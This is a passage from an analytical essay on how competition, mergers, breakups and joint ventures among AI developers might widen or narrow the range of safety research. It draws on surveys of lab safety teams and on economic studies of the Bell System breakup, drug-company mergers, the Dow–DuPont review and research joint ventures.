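The developers' safety policies are very similar. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) finds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI take the same basic approach. Each tests its models for dangerous capabilities during development and adds safeguards if it finds any. Their key concepts differ mainly in name. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, Anthropic watches for "capability thresholds" and Google DeepMind for "critical capability levels".

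By December 2025, twelve companies, including Meta and xAI, had published frontier AI safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. But these policies mostly describe how a developer will respond to a danger, so two developers with nearly identical policies could still be pursuing very different research into new safety methods.

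Seven experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public documents and a company survey. OpenAI reported teams or projects on interpretability, automated alignment research, oversight and control, tests for dangerous capabilities, and preventing models from scheming. Anthropic has teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards, and testing its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

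OpenAI's work on control and scheming fits Delaney and colleagues' prediction that companies would do more research in those areas. But readers can't tell from a list of teams how a developer chooses among projects, and Arb Research, which reviews technical safety work every year, found in 2025 that OpenAI had no public alignment agenda.

The index's reviewers questioned two of the most popular approaches, interpretability and monitoring a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), on the grounds that "detection is not prevention". If they are right, the two approaches share a weakness, since both could reveal a dangerous model without giving anyone a way to fix it. A developer that pursued both would then have a less varied safety portfolio than its list of teams suggests.

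**Other developers.** Meta has one team for testing, preparedness and alignment and another for AI security. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh. Among the Chinese developers, Z.ai reported a safety centre with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. DeepSeek had published no safety framework, and neither had Mistral, a French developer whose leaders tend to play down extreme risks.

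This information is incomplete, partly because xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Arb Research writes that Chinese companies often do not try to make their models safe. It also says they are severely short of computing power, so they may lack the minimum resources that some research directions need. A shortage of resources would not explain xAI's position as easily. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already found a large gap between the top three developers and the rest, including xAI and the Chinese companies.

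### Which developers work on which directions?

The table combines the surveys to show which developers pursue each of Delaney and colleagues' eleven directions, along with automated alignment research. Each entry gives one kind of public evidence. "Team" means a named team or project, and "Papers" means published research. "Staff" means someone Arb Research lists at the developer has worked on the direction, perhaps before joining. "Policy" means only that the developer's safety policy covers the subject, which is weak evidence of research. A dash means no such work appears in the surveys, though the developer may still be doing some.

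| Direction | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Papers | Papers | Papers | Team | – | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Team | Team | Papers | – | – | – |
| Robustness and safeguards | Team | Team | Policy | Policy | Policy | Team |
| Safety evaluations | Team | Team | Papers | Team | Policy | – |
| Power-seeking and scheming | Papers | Team | Papers | Policy | – | – |
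| Honest AI | Staff | Team | Staff | – | – | – |
| AI control | Staff | Team | Policy | Policy | – | – |
| Unlearning | Staff | Staff | Papers | – | – | – |
| Automated alignment research | Staff | Team | – | – | – | – |
| Model organisms | Papers | – | – | – | – | – |
| Safety by design | – | – | Papers | – | – | – |
| Multi-agent safety | – | – | Papers | – | – | – |

Together, the three leading developers cover all twelve directions. All three pursue eight of them, two pursue automated alignment research, and only one developer pursues each of the remaining three. Excluding entries based on policy alone, all three pursue only six.

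The first row probably understates the overlap. Arb Research reports that at most developers, the teams that refine models after initial training do this kind of work, and estimates that it occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff. The counts also depend on the search method. Delaney and colleagues counted no papers on multi-agent safety, but they noted that their search missed relevant research DeepMind had published.

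If Anthropic closed and nobody took over its work, the industry would lose one of its twelve research directions, model organisms. It would lose two without Google DeepMind and none without OpenAI. Meta, xAI and Z.ai add no direction that the leading three lack. Going from one developer to two therefore adds more variety than going from five to six, at least among these companies. This comparison counts a direction as covered whether one researcher or a large team works on it.

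The pattern resembles Letina's model, in which every firm pursues the cheap and promising directions and only one firm pursues each of the costlier ones. But shared beliefs about which research matters could produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know why a developer stays out of a direction. In Letina's model, the reason is that a rival's presence makes the work less profitable, whereas a developer whose managers doubt the idea would stay out even if no rival were working on it.

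### What happened when developers split, merged or closed teams?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It later published about half or more of the interpretability papers in the 2024 survey and pioneered model organisms, so the split may have widened the range of research. However, Chris Olah, one of the founders, had already worked on interpretability at OpenAI, so part of this research moved from one company to the other. OpenAI still has its own interpretability team.

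The survey starts in 2022, so it cannot compare the range of research before and after the split. Nobody knows what the founders would have worked on if they had stayed. Anthropic also attracted new investment, which makes it hard to separate the effect of having another developer from the effect of having more money.

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI organizations published less in 2024 than in 2023, and that the drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind. They mention two possible reasons: the company may want to keep results from competitors, and it may have shifted its focus from pure research to its Gemini products. Finke says that safety researchers he knows there seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

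A group can publish less without trying fewer ideas, so this might not mean that merging research groups narrows their work. Competition over chatbots was also growing at the time and could have made any developer more secretive. DeepMind had belonged to Google since 2014, so the merger combined two groups within one company and did not remove a competitor. It is better evidence about how a company organizes its research than about competition between companies.

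Even a count of safety papers before and after the merger would be hard to interpret, because Delaney and colleagues excluded Google Brain's papers until April 2023 and included the combined group's papers after that. The number of papers or directions could rise simply because the count covered more researchers.

In May 2024, OpenAI closed Superalignment, its team for controlling future superhuman systems. The team had used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons do in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The team wanted AI systems to help with safety research. Delaney and colleagues report that Jan Leike, who had co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, announced that he would continue this work at Anthropic.

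This is the clearest case of a competitor hiring a safety researcher after a developer closed his team. Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI in 2025, so the work might have declined if no rival had hired him. By 2026, however, OpenAI was again reporting a project on automating alignment research.

Without Anthropic, Leike might have continued at a university or a nonprofit, though probably with less access to the most capable models. Competition may also have contributed to the team's closure, if pressure to release products made OpenAI less willing to fund long-term research. One team's history cannot show whether competition preserves more safety research than it displaces.

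### Are developers becoming more alike?

Better data exist on what models can do than on what safety researchers work on. Raman and colleagues studied 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. They compared performance in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, using ratings from LM Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

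The models are becoming more equal in overall quality. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the best model and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the best and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Developers tend to improve most in the categories where they are furthest behind. If a developer trails the leader by ten more points in a category, its next release gains about 4.8 more points there.

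To find out whether developers keep distinct strengths, Raman and colleagues adjusted scores for each developer's overall quality and each category's typical score. They found no common profile across developers, although some resemble each other. For example, Google's and Meta's models are relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer stayed above or below what its overall quality would predict in every quarter. Developers became more specialized at first but have recently become somewhat less so.

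None of this measures safety research. A developer that falls behind in coding can see its low score and lose customers, but no similar ranking shows whether it has neglected model organisms. The study does show that competitors can become equally good without becoming the same. Its theoretical part also shows that different skills don't necessarily create variety. In one example, two developers with very different strengths end up with almost identical profiles because the same set of scores rewards them both.

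The study also records how competition has changed. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4 between July 2024 and September 2026. If more competition broadens safety research, the range of that research should have widened over the same period. The simplest way to check would be to repeat Delaney and colleagues' survey with the same methods, but nobody seems to have done so.

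### What the public record leaves out

Developers keep some safety research private, so paper counts understate some research areas more than others. Delaney and colleagues note that robustness research can help attackers get around a safeguard, so companies may not publish it. Companies may also hold back safety methods that make a model more useful, because competitors could copy them. Interpretability research is less risky to publish, so its large share of the papers may overstate its share of the work.

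Broad categories can hide variety as well as duplication. Three developers that all work on enhancing human feedback may be studying three different methods, though all three could still fail if they share a premise that turns out to be false.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort, because one paper might describe a month of work by a single researcher and another a year of work by a large team with a lot of computing power. A better measure of how developers divide their resources would be the staff and computing power assigned to each project, including failed ones, but no developer seems to publish these figures.

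Even complete figures would not show what a monopolist would do, because several developers competed throughout the years these surveys cover. One company that employed all the same researchers might keep all twelve directions in the table, or drop the three that only one developer now pursues.

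## What do studies of other industries find?

In other industries, governments have broken up monopolists and rival firms have merged, so economists can measure how research changed afterwards. Most of their studies look at patents, spending or finished projects, but a study of the American telephone monopoly also measured how many different approaches inventors tried.

### The breakup of the Bell System

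In the 1970s, the Bell System provided about 85% of local and long-distance telephone service in the United States and made 82% of telephone equipment. Competitors complained that it refused to connect their equipment and long-distance calls to its local network. The Department of Justice sued in 1974. In January 1982, Bell agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms two years later. Its parent company, AT&T, kept the equipment factories, the long-distance business and the research arm, Bell Laboratories.

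*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. It uses the patent office's classification, which sorts inventions into groups and then narrow subgroups. For example, the group for data-switching networks has separate subgroups for bus, loop and star networks. The paper counts a group as affected if Bell received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, which gives 232 affected groups and 6,144 comparison groups.

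Watzinger and Schnitzer measured variety by counting the subgroups in which somebody filed a patent in a given year. This is close to counting the directions that at least one firm pursues. The table shows how the affected technologies changed between 1982 and 1990, compared with the other technologies and with 1981.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patents | +19.0% | 7.0% to 31.1% |
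| Patents, excluding Bell's | +20.8% | 7.7% to 34.0% |
| Subgroups with at least one patent | +7.0% | 1.2% to 12.8% |
| The same, excluding Bell's patents | +8.9% | 3.9% to 14.9% |
| Similarity of patents' text to that of the previous five years | −4.8% | −10.6% to +1.1% |

Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that Bell had tried too few approaches. However, a larger number of patents will reach more subgroups even if inventors are no more adventurous. If 40 patents fell at random among 40 subgroups, about 25 subgroups would get at least one. With 48 patents, about 28 would. That 10% rise is larger than the 7% rise in the study. The similarity of patents' text depends much less on the number of patents, but the confidence interval for its change includes zero. The breakup seems to have widened the range of research by increasing the amount of research in the field. The evidence that inventors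 also spread out more is weak.

The extra patents probably reflect real research, since research spending at other telecommunications companies also rose, from 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983. A new federal appeals court and the arrival of software patents could also have encouraged firms to patent more in the early 1980s. Without software and data patents, the increase is still 16%. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise of 15% in oil technologies after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911.

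Firms that already held patents accounted for 63% of the increase after the Bell breakup. Many of them had the skills to compete with Bell but could not reach its customers. Bell bought 92% of its equipment from its own factories in 1982 and 58% in 1986. AI developers can already sell to customers without a dominant rival's permission, so adding one more developer would probably increase variety less than the Bell breakup did. A closer parallel would be a dominant developer that refused to let outside safety researchers study its best models. Opening those models to researchers might widen the range of research without splitting up the company.

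### Did monopoly profit pay for broad research?

Bell is also the best example supporting the opposite argument, that a secure monopoly can afford to explore. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. In 1950, it employed about 1% of the scientists and engineers in the United States.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, explain why Bell, a telephone company, did so much basic science. When Bell founded its laboratory in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with electric communication, and Bell was large enough to expect to use most discoveries somewhere. The laboratory's first head of research included physiology, psychology and meteorology among his department's subjects. In 1934, a government investigation found that Bell controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of the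 inventions. Regulators also set Bell's prices to give it a return on its investment, so it could pay for work with no immediate use.

Safety researchers face similar uncertainty. But a dominant AI developer would not necessarily have Bell's guaranteed income, and most large companies, including most monopolists, have not produced anything like Bell Laboratories.

Bell also did research across many sciences but held back inventions that might hurt its main business. Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Laboratories in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared people would use the telephone less if someone might record their conversations. A single AI developer could similarly fund unusual basic research and still avoid safety methods that threatened its products.

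In 1956, Bell settled a government lawsuit that sought to break it up, agreeing to license 7,820 patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues found that Bell then shifted its research towards telecommunications. This fits the idea that Bell had explored widely because it could use discoveries in many businesses.

Over the next five years, other companies' patents cited the free Bell patents 17% more often than they would otherwise have done. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% for large, older companies. Citations did not increase in telecommunications equipment, because Bell still bought from its own factories and competitors had few customers. Publishing safety methods may have a similarly limited effect if only a few developers have the models and computing power needed to build on them.

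When Bell was broken up in 1984, many people feared that Bell Laboratories would lose money and turn to short-term work. Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric to estimate Bell's patenting without the breakup. They found that, compared with this estimate, Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a drop of 24%, but about 16 more a year that ranked in the top 10% by later citations.

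AT&T's research budget rose from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, and the laboratory still spent about a tenth of its budget on basic research, according to a 1989 magazine article that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote. The laboratory's president said in the same article that ideas were becoming products about 30% faster. That could mean less waste, or that researchers had begun to favour ideas with quick uses. The patent data end in 1990, which may be too early to show a decline in research that takes decades to prove useful.

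### What happens to overlapping projects after a purchase?

Drug companies offer more cases than telephone monopolies do, because they often buy each other. In the 2000s, Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug that treats infantile spasms. In 2013, it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, define a killer acquisition as a purchase in which the buyer intends to end the project and prevent future competition. They followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 firms started between 1989 and 2010. A project overlapped with its buyer's work if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same disease that worked in the same way. After the purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue than projects without overlap. The two groups had developed at similar rates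 before the purchase.

The effect appeared mainly where few similar drugs competed and where the buyer's own patent had a long time to run, which is when a buyer has the most profit to protect. Cunningham and colleagues also tested more innocent explanations, such as buyers wanting the staff, but only 22% of the inventors went on to work for the buyer. They estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions were killer acquisitions. The effect on society is still unclear, because the chance of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new projects.

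These numbers may overstate the loss of variety in research. A buyer that ended an overlapping project still had its own drug or project that worked in the same way, so the industry may have lost a second attempt at a research direction but not the direction itself. If one AI developer bought another and closed the acquired company's interpretability team while keeping its own, the number of research directions would not change, but the industry would lose an independent check.

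**Projects the buyer does not understand.** A newer study, *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?* (Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers, 2025), finds that overlap can protect a project. It followed 1,345 diabetes drug projects, of which 144 changed owners, and compared the text of buyers' and sellers' patents to measure how close their technologies were. When a company that already sold diabetes drugs bought a project close to its own in both technology and the way the drug worked, the project was less likely to end than similar projects that did not change owners. The buyer's own projects were also less likely to end, and both sides' projects led to more new patents than in other deals.

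These buyers were not the market leaders, so the result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the effect was strongest where competition was weak. It comes from a small share of the 144 projects, so it is less certain than an average across thousands of projects.

Early projects were more likely to end and led to fewer new patents when the buyer had no diabetes research of its own. If AI developers behave the same way, a takeover would put an unusual safety project at greater risk than one that resembled the buyer's own work. Takeovers would then reduce the variety of safety research even if no buyer wanted to suppress a rival.

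### Do mergers reduce research overall?

*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compared merged European drug companies with similar companies that had not merged. Patenting and research spending fell substantially after mergers, at both the merged companies and their rivals. The declines were concentrated in markets with a lot of research and in technologies where the merging companies and their rivals had overlapped. Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers* quotes a summary of an earlier version, in which Haucap and Stiebale put the fall at rivals at more than 20% within four years.

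The fall at rivals matters because one might expect them to take up the projects a merged company drops. But matching companies on past behaviour cannot remove every difference between them. A company might merge because it knows its research is going badly, and its rivals might be running out of ideas in the same field. In *Merger effects on innovation*, Haucap himself calls the case for a general presumption about mergers and innovation relatively weak.

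Patents and spending are also indirect measures. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (2025), from an economic consultancy, argues that patients benefit most directly when companies launch new drugs. None of these three measures would show whether companies were trying different approaches.

This research may also be biased. Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova (2025), in *The Effect of Mergers on Innovation*, point out that economists can easily see when a merged company ends a project similar to an existing product. They have more trouble seeing that an entirely new product exists only because of a merger, or that one is missing because two rivals never merged. The same applies to safety research, where the news covers the closure of a team but not the absence of a research direction that nobody started.

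### The dispute over Dow and DuPont

The European Commission had to judge such effects in advance when it reviewed the merger of Dow and DuPont, chemical companies that both developed pesticides. Part of its case concerned overlapping lines of research, some of them far from becoming products. Das and colleagues summarize the reasoning. Each company had an incentive to develop new products because they would win sales from the other. After the merger, the replacement effect would weaken that incentive, because some of those sales would already belong to the merged company. The Commission approved the merger in 2017 on conditions meant to protect innovation.

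Economists call this reasoning the innovation theory of harm. It allows regulators to object to a merger that would do no harm in the markets for existing products (Denicolò and Polo, 2018, *The innovation theory of harm*). *EU merger control and the innovation theory of harm* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017) raised the concern that regulators would presume such mergers to be harmful and that companies would find it very difficult to prove otherwise. It also questioned the Commission's apparent use of patent counts and citations to measure each company's strength in research. That method would miss most safety research, since developers seem to hold few patents on alignment methods.

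Das and colleagues argue that the Commission overlooked a benefit of mergers. Suppose a first discovery would earn 100 alone, but only 30 if a rival brought out a similar product. Research costs 20 and has a 40% chance of showing that the idea works. If it does, a second version is certain to succeed. A company with a rival would expect to earn 12 from being first, which is less than the cost of the research, so it would not try. A merged company would expect to earn 40 and would go ahead. It would then block the second version, because two similar products would earn only 60 together, compared with 100 for one.

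In this example, the merger leads to a discovery that competition would not, but then prevents the follow-up. Das and colleagues therefore see a stronger case for mergers when nobody knows whether an idea will work than when researchers know how to proceed. In their model, rivals also delay uncertain research because each hopes to learn from the other's results without doing the research itself.

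This could apply to exploratory safety research, but the model has only one direction, so it can't show whether a merged company would try several. One of the paper's own examples also suggests that competition can help, because a competitor tried what a larger company had put off. Google had advanced language models before 2022 but held back from selling them to the public, which Das and colleagues attribute to doubts about whether such products would succeed. OpenAI, which had different expectations, then released ChatGPT.

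Other economists have found that mergers can raise or lower research spending, depending on the model. In *Mergers and R&D Investment*, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2026) trace some of the disagreement to what happens when one of two laboratories fails. A merged company may have more reason than an independent one to invest in one laboratory if the other fails and less if the other succeeds, or the reverse. The result can therefore depend on how likely success was before the merger. In some standard models, a merger increases research only if the companies were doing little beforehand, while in another it does so only if they were doing a lot. A regulator would need to know which model fits AI safety before using either result.

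### Patented drugs and published safety methods

Gilbert finds that competition generally encourages innovation when inventors have exclusive rights and generally discourages it when they don't. Drug companies usually hold patents on their products, so results from drug research may make competition look better for safety research than it is. Gilbert also finds modest support for the idea that large companies gain more from better production methods because they can apply them to more output. A safety method that a developer uses in training all its models resembles a production method in this respect.

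Publication also makes killer acquisitions less likely in safety research. A developer that buys a rival can close the rival's alignment team but can't withdraw the papers the team has published. The buyer also has less to gain, because most safety methods don't take customers away from it. The risk is greater for unpublished work that could damage the buyer, such as a project showing that its models can deceive people.

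Economists could follow drug projects from one owner to another because a commercial database records each project's progress. Without a similar record, outsiders would struggle to trace AI safety projects through a merger such as that of Google Brain and DeepMind.

Even a complete record would leave out research that never began. Drug companies start many projects that a later merger might end, because patients, insurers and governments pay for successful drugs. If a line of safety research mainly benefits the public, companies may never start a project that a buyer could close, and observing a merger or a breakup would not reveal how much research had been missing.

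## Can joint research, a single public project or outside funding widen the range?

Competing developers could do safety research together and still sell rival products, an arrangement economists call a research joint venture. Several rival carmakers are already jointly exploring alternatives to lithium-ion batteries, which have serious drawbacks and no clear successor. Brunner and colleagues work out when such ventures widen the range of research and when they narrow it.

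### When does a joint venture widen the range?

The model has two firms that choose among many directions, only one of which is right, as in Letina's work. If they form a joint venture, they pool their research budgets, choose directions together, split the costs equally and both receive whatever they find. Then they compete for customers as before.

A venture never pays for the same direction twice, but it also stops either firm from getting ahead. A firm working alone values success at π(I,0) − π(0,0) if its rival stays out of the direction. The venture values success at 2[π(I,I) − π(0,0)], the two firms' combined gain when both have the innovation. If borrowing costs nothing, the venture covers more directions than the competitors when

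π(I,I) − π(0,0) > π(I,0) − π(I,I).

A firm must gain more when both firms improve than it loses when its rival catches up. This happens when competition for customers is weak.

The earlier example with 100 directions, where the two competitors cover 80, does not meet this condition. Each firm earns 10 if neither has the innovation and 30 if both do, so a venture's success would raise their combined earnings by only 40. At a 1% chance per direction, each direction is worth 0.4 to the venture, so it would cover 40 directions.

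Now suppose customers rarely switch suppliers. Each firm still earns 10 if neither has the innovation, but 50 if both do. If only one has it, that firm earns 70 and its rival earns 5. The competitors cover 60 directions, while a joint venture would gain 80 and cover 80 directions.

A venture can also help when outside money is expensive. Suppose each firm has 4 units of its own money to spend and pays 50% interest on anything it borrows. Each earns 40 if neither has the innovation and 60 if both do. If only one does, it earns 85 and its rival earns 18. The table shows this case with and without the interest charge. The research costs shown exclude interest.

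| Competition and finance | Competitors cover | Competitors duplicate | Competitors' research cost | Venture covers | Venture's research cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intense, no interest | 80 | 30 | 37.1 | 40 | 8.2 |
| Weak, no interest | 60 | 45 | 28.7 | 80 | 32.4 |
| Moderate, no interest | 45 | 42 | 19.4 | 40 | 8.2 |
| Moderate, 50% interest | 30 | 28 | 8.7 | 39 | 7.8 |

In the last row, the competitors have to borrow because both pay for the same 28 cheapest directions. The venture has 8 to spend and duplicates nothing, so it can pay for 39 directions without borrowing. It covers more directions while spending less. Brunner and colleagues stress that research spending can therefore be a misleading measure of innovation.

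Expensive finance is not enough by itself. When competition is moderate or intense, the firms must also have large enough budgets of their own to pay for a wider range once they stop duplicating each other's research. The interest rate in this example would have to exceed 12.5%.

The largest AI developers can raise a lot of money, so interest rates may matter little to them. But Brunner and colleagues point out that the budget could also represent researchers' time or a laboratory's capacity, which a firm can expand only at a higher cost. Experienced safety researchers and computing power fit that description. Two developers that have plenty of money but too few specialists might gain as much from ending duplication as two that are short of cash.

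Firms will sometimes agree to a venture that narrows their research. In the third row, the range shrinks from 45 directions to 40, but the firms' combined expected profit rises from 78 to 88, mostly because they save 11 on research. In the first row, their profit would fall from 30 to 28, so they would refuse. So a proposal by developers to combine their safety research is not evidence that the combined research would be broader.

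Safety also depends on how many developers end up with a working method. A venture gives its results to every member. Even in the first row, where the venture covers half as many directions, the chance that both firms have the innovation rises from 30% to 40%. If one unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, society might prefer the venture despite its narrower range.

Brunner and colleagues also consider the case where a rival may be able to copy a successful method without paying for a license. Under intense competition, the joint venture covers more research directions than the competitors do once the chance of copying exceeds two thirds. If copying is certain, the competitors cover 20 directions and the venture still covers 40. Joint research therefore looks better for safety work that developers publish or cannot keep secret.

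Licensing has the opposite effect. In the weak-competition case, a firm that succeeded alone could sell its rival a licence and keep almost all of the combined profit. Succeeding alone would then be worth 85, and the competitors would cover 85 directions, more than the venture's 80.

In the model, both firms know every direction's cost and chance of success, so they don't disagree about which directions are promising. Real developers might disagree and would need a joint committee to decide, and a direction that only one of them believed in might lose its funding. With four firms, two rival ventures would preserve some independence. Brunner and colleagues find that both ventures would still pursue the same cheapest directions, and that they widen the range under conditions similar to those for a single venture of two firms.

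### What do developers do together now?

Developers have cooperated on tests, standards and grants to outsiders, but none of these arrangements seems to divide research directions among the developers themselves.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to cooperate on safety. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 organizations that share more than $5 million, or roughly $450,000 each. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation, and synthetic content. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors meant to catch scheming AI agents, using only what can be seen from outside the model. The California Institute of Technology is working on ways to detect dangerous proteins designed to imitate known ones.

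These calls for proposals steer outside researchers towards certain topics, but they do not commit any developer to start or stop a line of research. The topics also overlap with the leading developers' existing work, since all of them test their models for biological and cyber risks.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a closer form of cooperation, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. The companies used tests they had already developed separately, which gave each an independent check on its models. Designing a shared set of tests would have saved some effort but reduced that independence.

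The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, also covers company practices. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, check that its controls work, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

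These commitments don't specify which safety methods a company should investigate. Auditors could widen the range of research by finding problems that a company had missed, but they could also narrow it if every company has its researchers work on passing the same audit. The effect depends largely on whether the standards require a particular result or a particular method.

Other proposals would slow development. Gan models a common limit on the share of computing power that each developer may use to make its AI more capable. The earlier comparison between 18 and 69 months suggests that such a limit would leave more time for safety research, though it would not show researchers which directions to pursue.

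Why haven't developers gone further? Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each company would like everyone to be careful but fears being the only one. They list five conditions that make cooperation easier:

- The companies trust each other.
- They gain a lot if all of them cooperate.
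- A company loses little if it cooperates and others do not.
- A company gains little by letting the others down.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Exchanging tests of released models meets most of these conditions, because it reveals little about how a developer builds its products. Joint work on training methods is harder, because a developer that shared a better way to train on human feedback could lose customers to a partner that withheld its own findings. Joint research is probably easiest to arrange in directions with little commercial value, such as model organisms or failures involving several developers' AI systems. These are also among the directions that the fewest developers pursue.

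Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, recommend collaborating on shared research and engineering problems as one of four ways to build cooperation. They assume that being first to market brings at least a moderate advantage. Without that advantage, companies have less reason to cut corners and less need to cooperate.

### Does competition law stand in the way?

American law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. But under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts judge research joint ventures by a rule of reason, weighing a venture's benefits against its harm to competition. Firms that notify the government of their venture also avoid the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. According to Gan, Department of Justice guidance also applies the rule of reason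 to qualifying work on common standards.

The European Union assesses a joint venture either as a merger or under Article 101 of its treaty, depending on how independently the venture operates. Under Article 101, an agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it produces large enough efficiency gains and meets certain other conditions. The EU automatically exempts some research agreements between competitors, but only if the companies' combined market share is no more than 25%. The leading AI developers would probably exceed that limit and have to justify their agreement individually.

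The law therefore allows some joint safety research, though developers might not know in advance where the limits are. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

Two developers can exchange safety tests without restricting what either one does. But if they agreed that one would study interpretability and the other AI control, each would be promising not to compete in a line of research. The European Commission objected to the loss of this kind of competition when Dow merged with DuPont. A regulator might be right to object, because the firms in the third row of the table profit by narrowing their research. Brunner and colleagues also cite evidence that research ventures between competitors can lead to collusion in selling products, a possibility their own model rules out.

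Agreements to slow down are harder to defend, because they limit what developers offer customers. Gan argues that the law should treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. But Gan's model contains no prices or customer demand, so it cannot show that an exemption would be harmless.

The US Defense Production Act is one possible template for joint safety research. It lets the president authorize voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials supervise the meetings, which would make it harder for companies to use safety as a cover for fixing prices. This supervision would also give the government a say in which research the companies discussed.

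An exemption meant to widen the range of research could be limited to letting developers tell each other what they are working on and what has failed. It could still forbid them from promising to stay out of a direction. In the earlier example, competitors covered 63 directions when they could not coordinate and 80 when they knew each other's choices. They could get that benefit without forming a venture or giving up the right to disagree.

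### One project or several?

Some people want to go much further and put advanced AI development in a single project. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would run a single project to build superintelligence, and he thought this would be better than leaving the work to startups. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would give one international organization the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI.

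Forethought tentatively opposes a single public project, mainly because of concerns about the concentration of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that an American Manhattan Project for AI could provoke rivals into sabotage or escalation. Neither supporters nor critics of a single project have said much about the range of safety research.

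A single project might widen the range of research because its teams could see each other's failures and avoid duplication, and because it could afford experiments too large for any one developer. A public project would also have reason to fund work that protects people who never buy AI products. But a single project might also narrow the range, because one group of leaders would decide which ideas were worth trying.

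An example suggests when each consideration matters more. Suppose there are ten good directions, each costing 5, and the managers of any organization recognize six of them. Three developers with safety budgets of 8 can fund one direction each, so together they cover at most three. A single project with their combined budget of 24 can fund four.

If every budget were two and a half times as large, each developer could fund four directions. Together they could cover about nine if they judged independently and avoided overlap, because most good directions would convince at least one of them. The single project could fund twelve but would still recognize only six. Larger budgets are one of the main attractions of a single project, but they would leave its research more limited by its leaders' judgment.

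The Manhattan Project shows how a single public project can both widen and narrow the range of research. In 1942, the scientists in charge could not tell which method of producing material for a bomb would work, so they backed five at once. Few private firms could have afforded that. By the end of the year they had dropped one of the five, the gas centrifuge, which later became the world's main way of enriching uranium. They had good reasons, since the machines kept breaking down and they were working to a wartime deadline, but there was no competing American project to continue the work.

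Like a single developer, a single project could give several divisions their own budgets, but one director could still merge them to save money. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of laboratories in several countries instead of one central laboratory, partly to avoid a single point of failure. These laboratories could share computing power and results without answering to a single research committee.

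The effect on the range also depends heavily on whether private developers may continue. An international laboratory that worked alongside them would add another set of judgments and could concentrate on what they neglect. An exclusive project would remove the private developers' judgments. If it hired their researchers and kept their teams, the range might not change much at first, but a researcher whose idea the project rejected could no longer take it to a rival.

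A government that wants research on a neglected direction can pay a university or a nonprofit to do it, so the benefits of public money do not require a single public project.

### How do outside funders choose directions?

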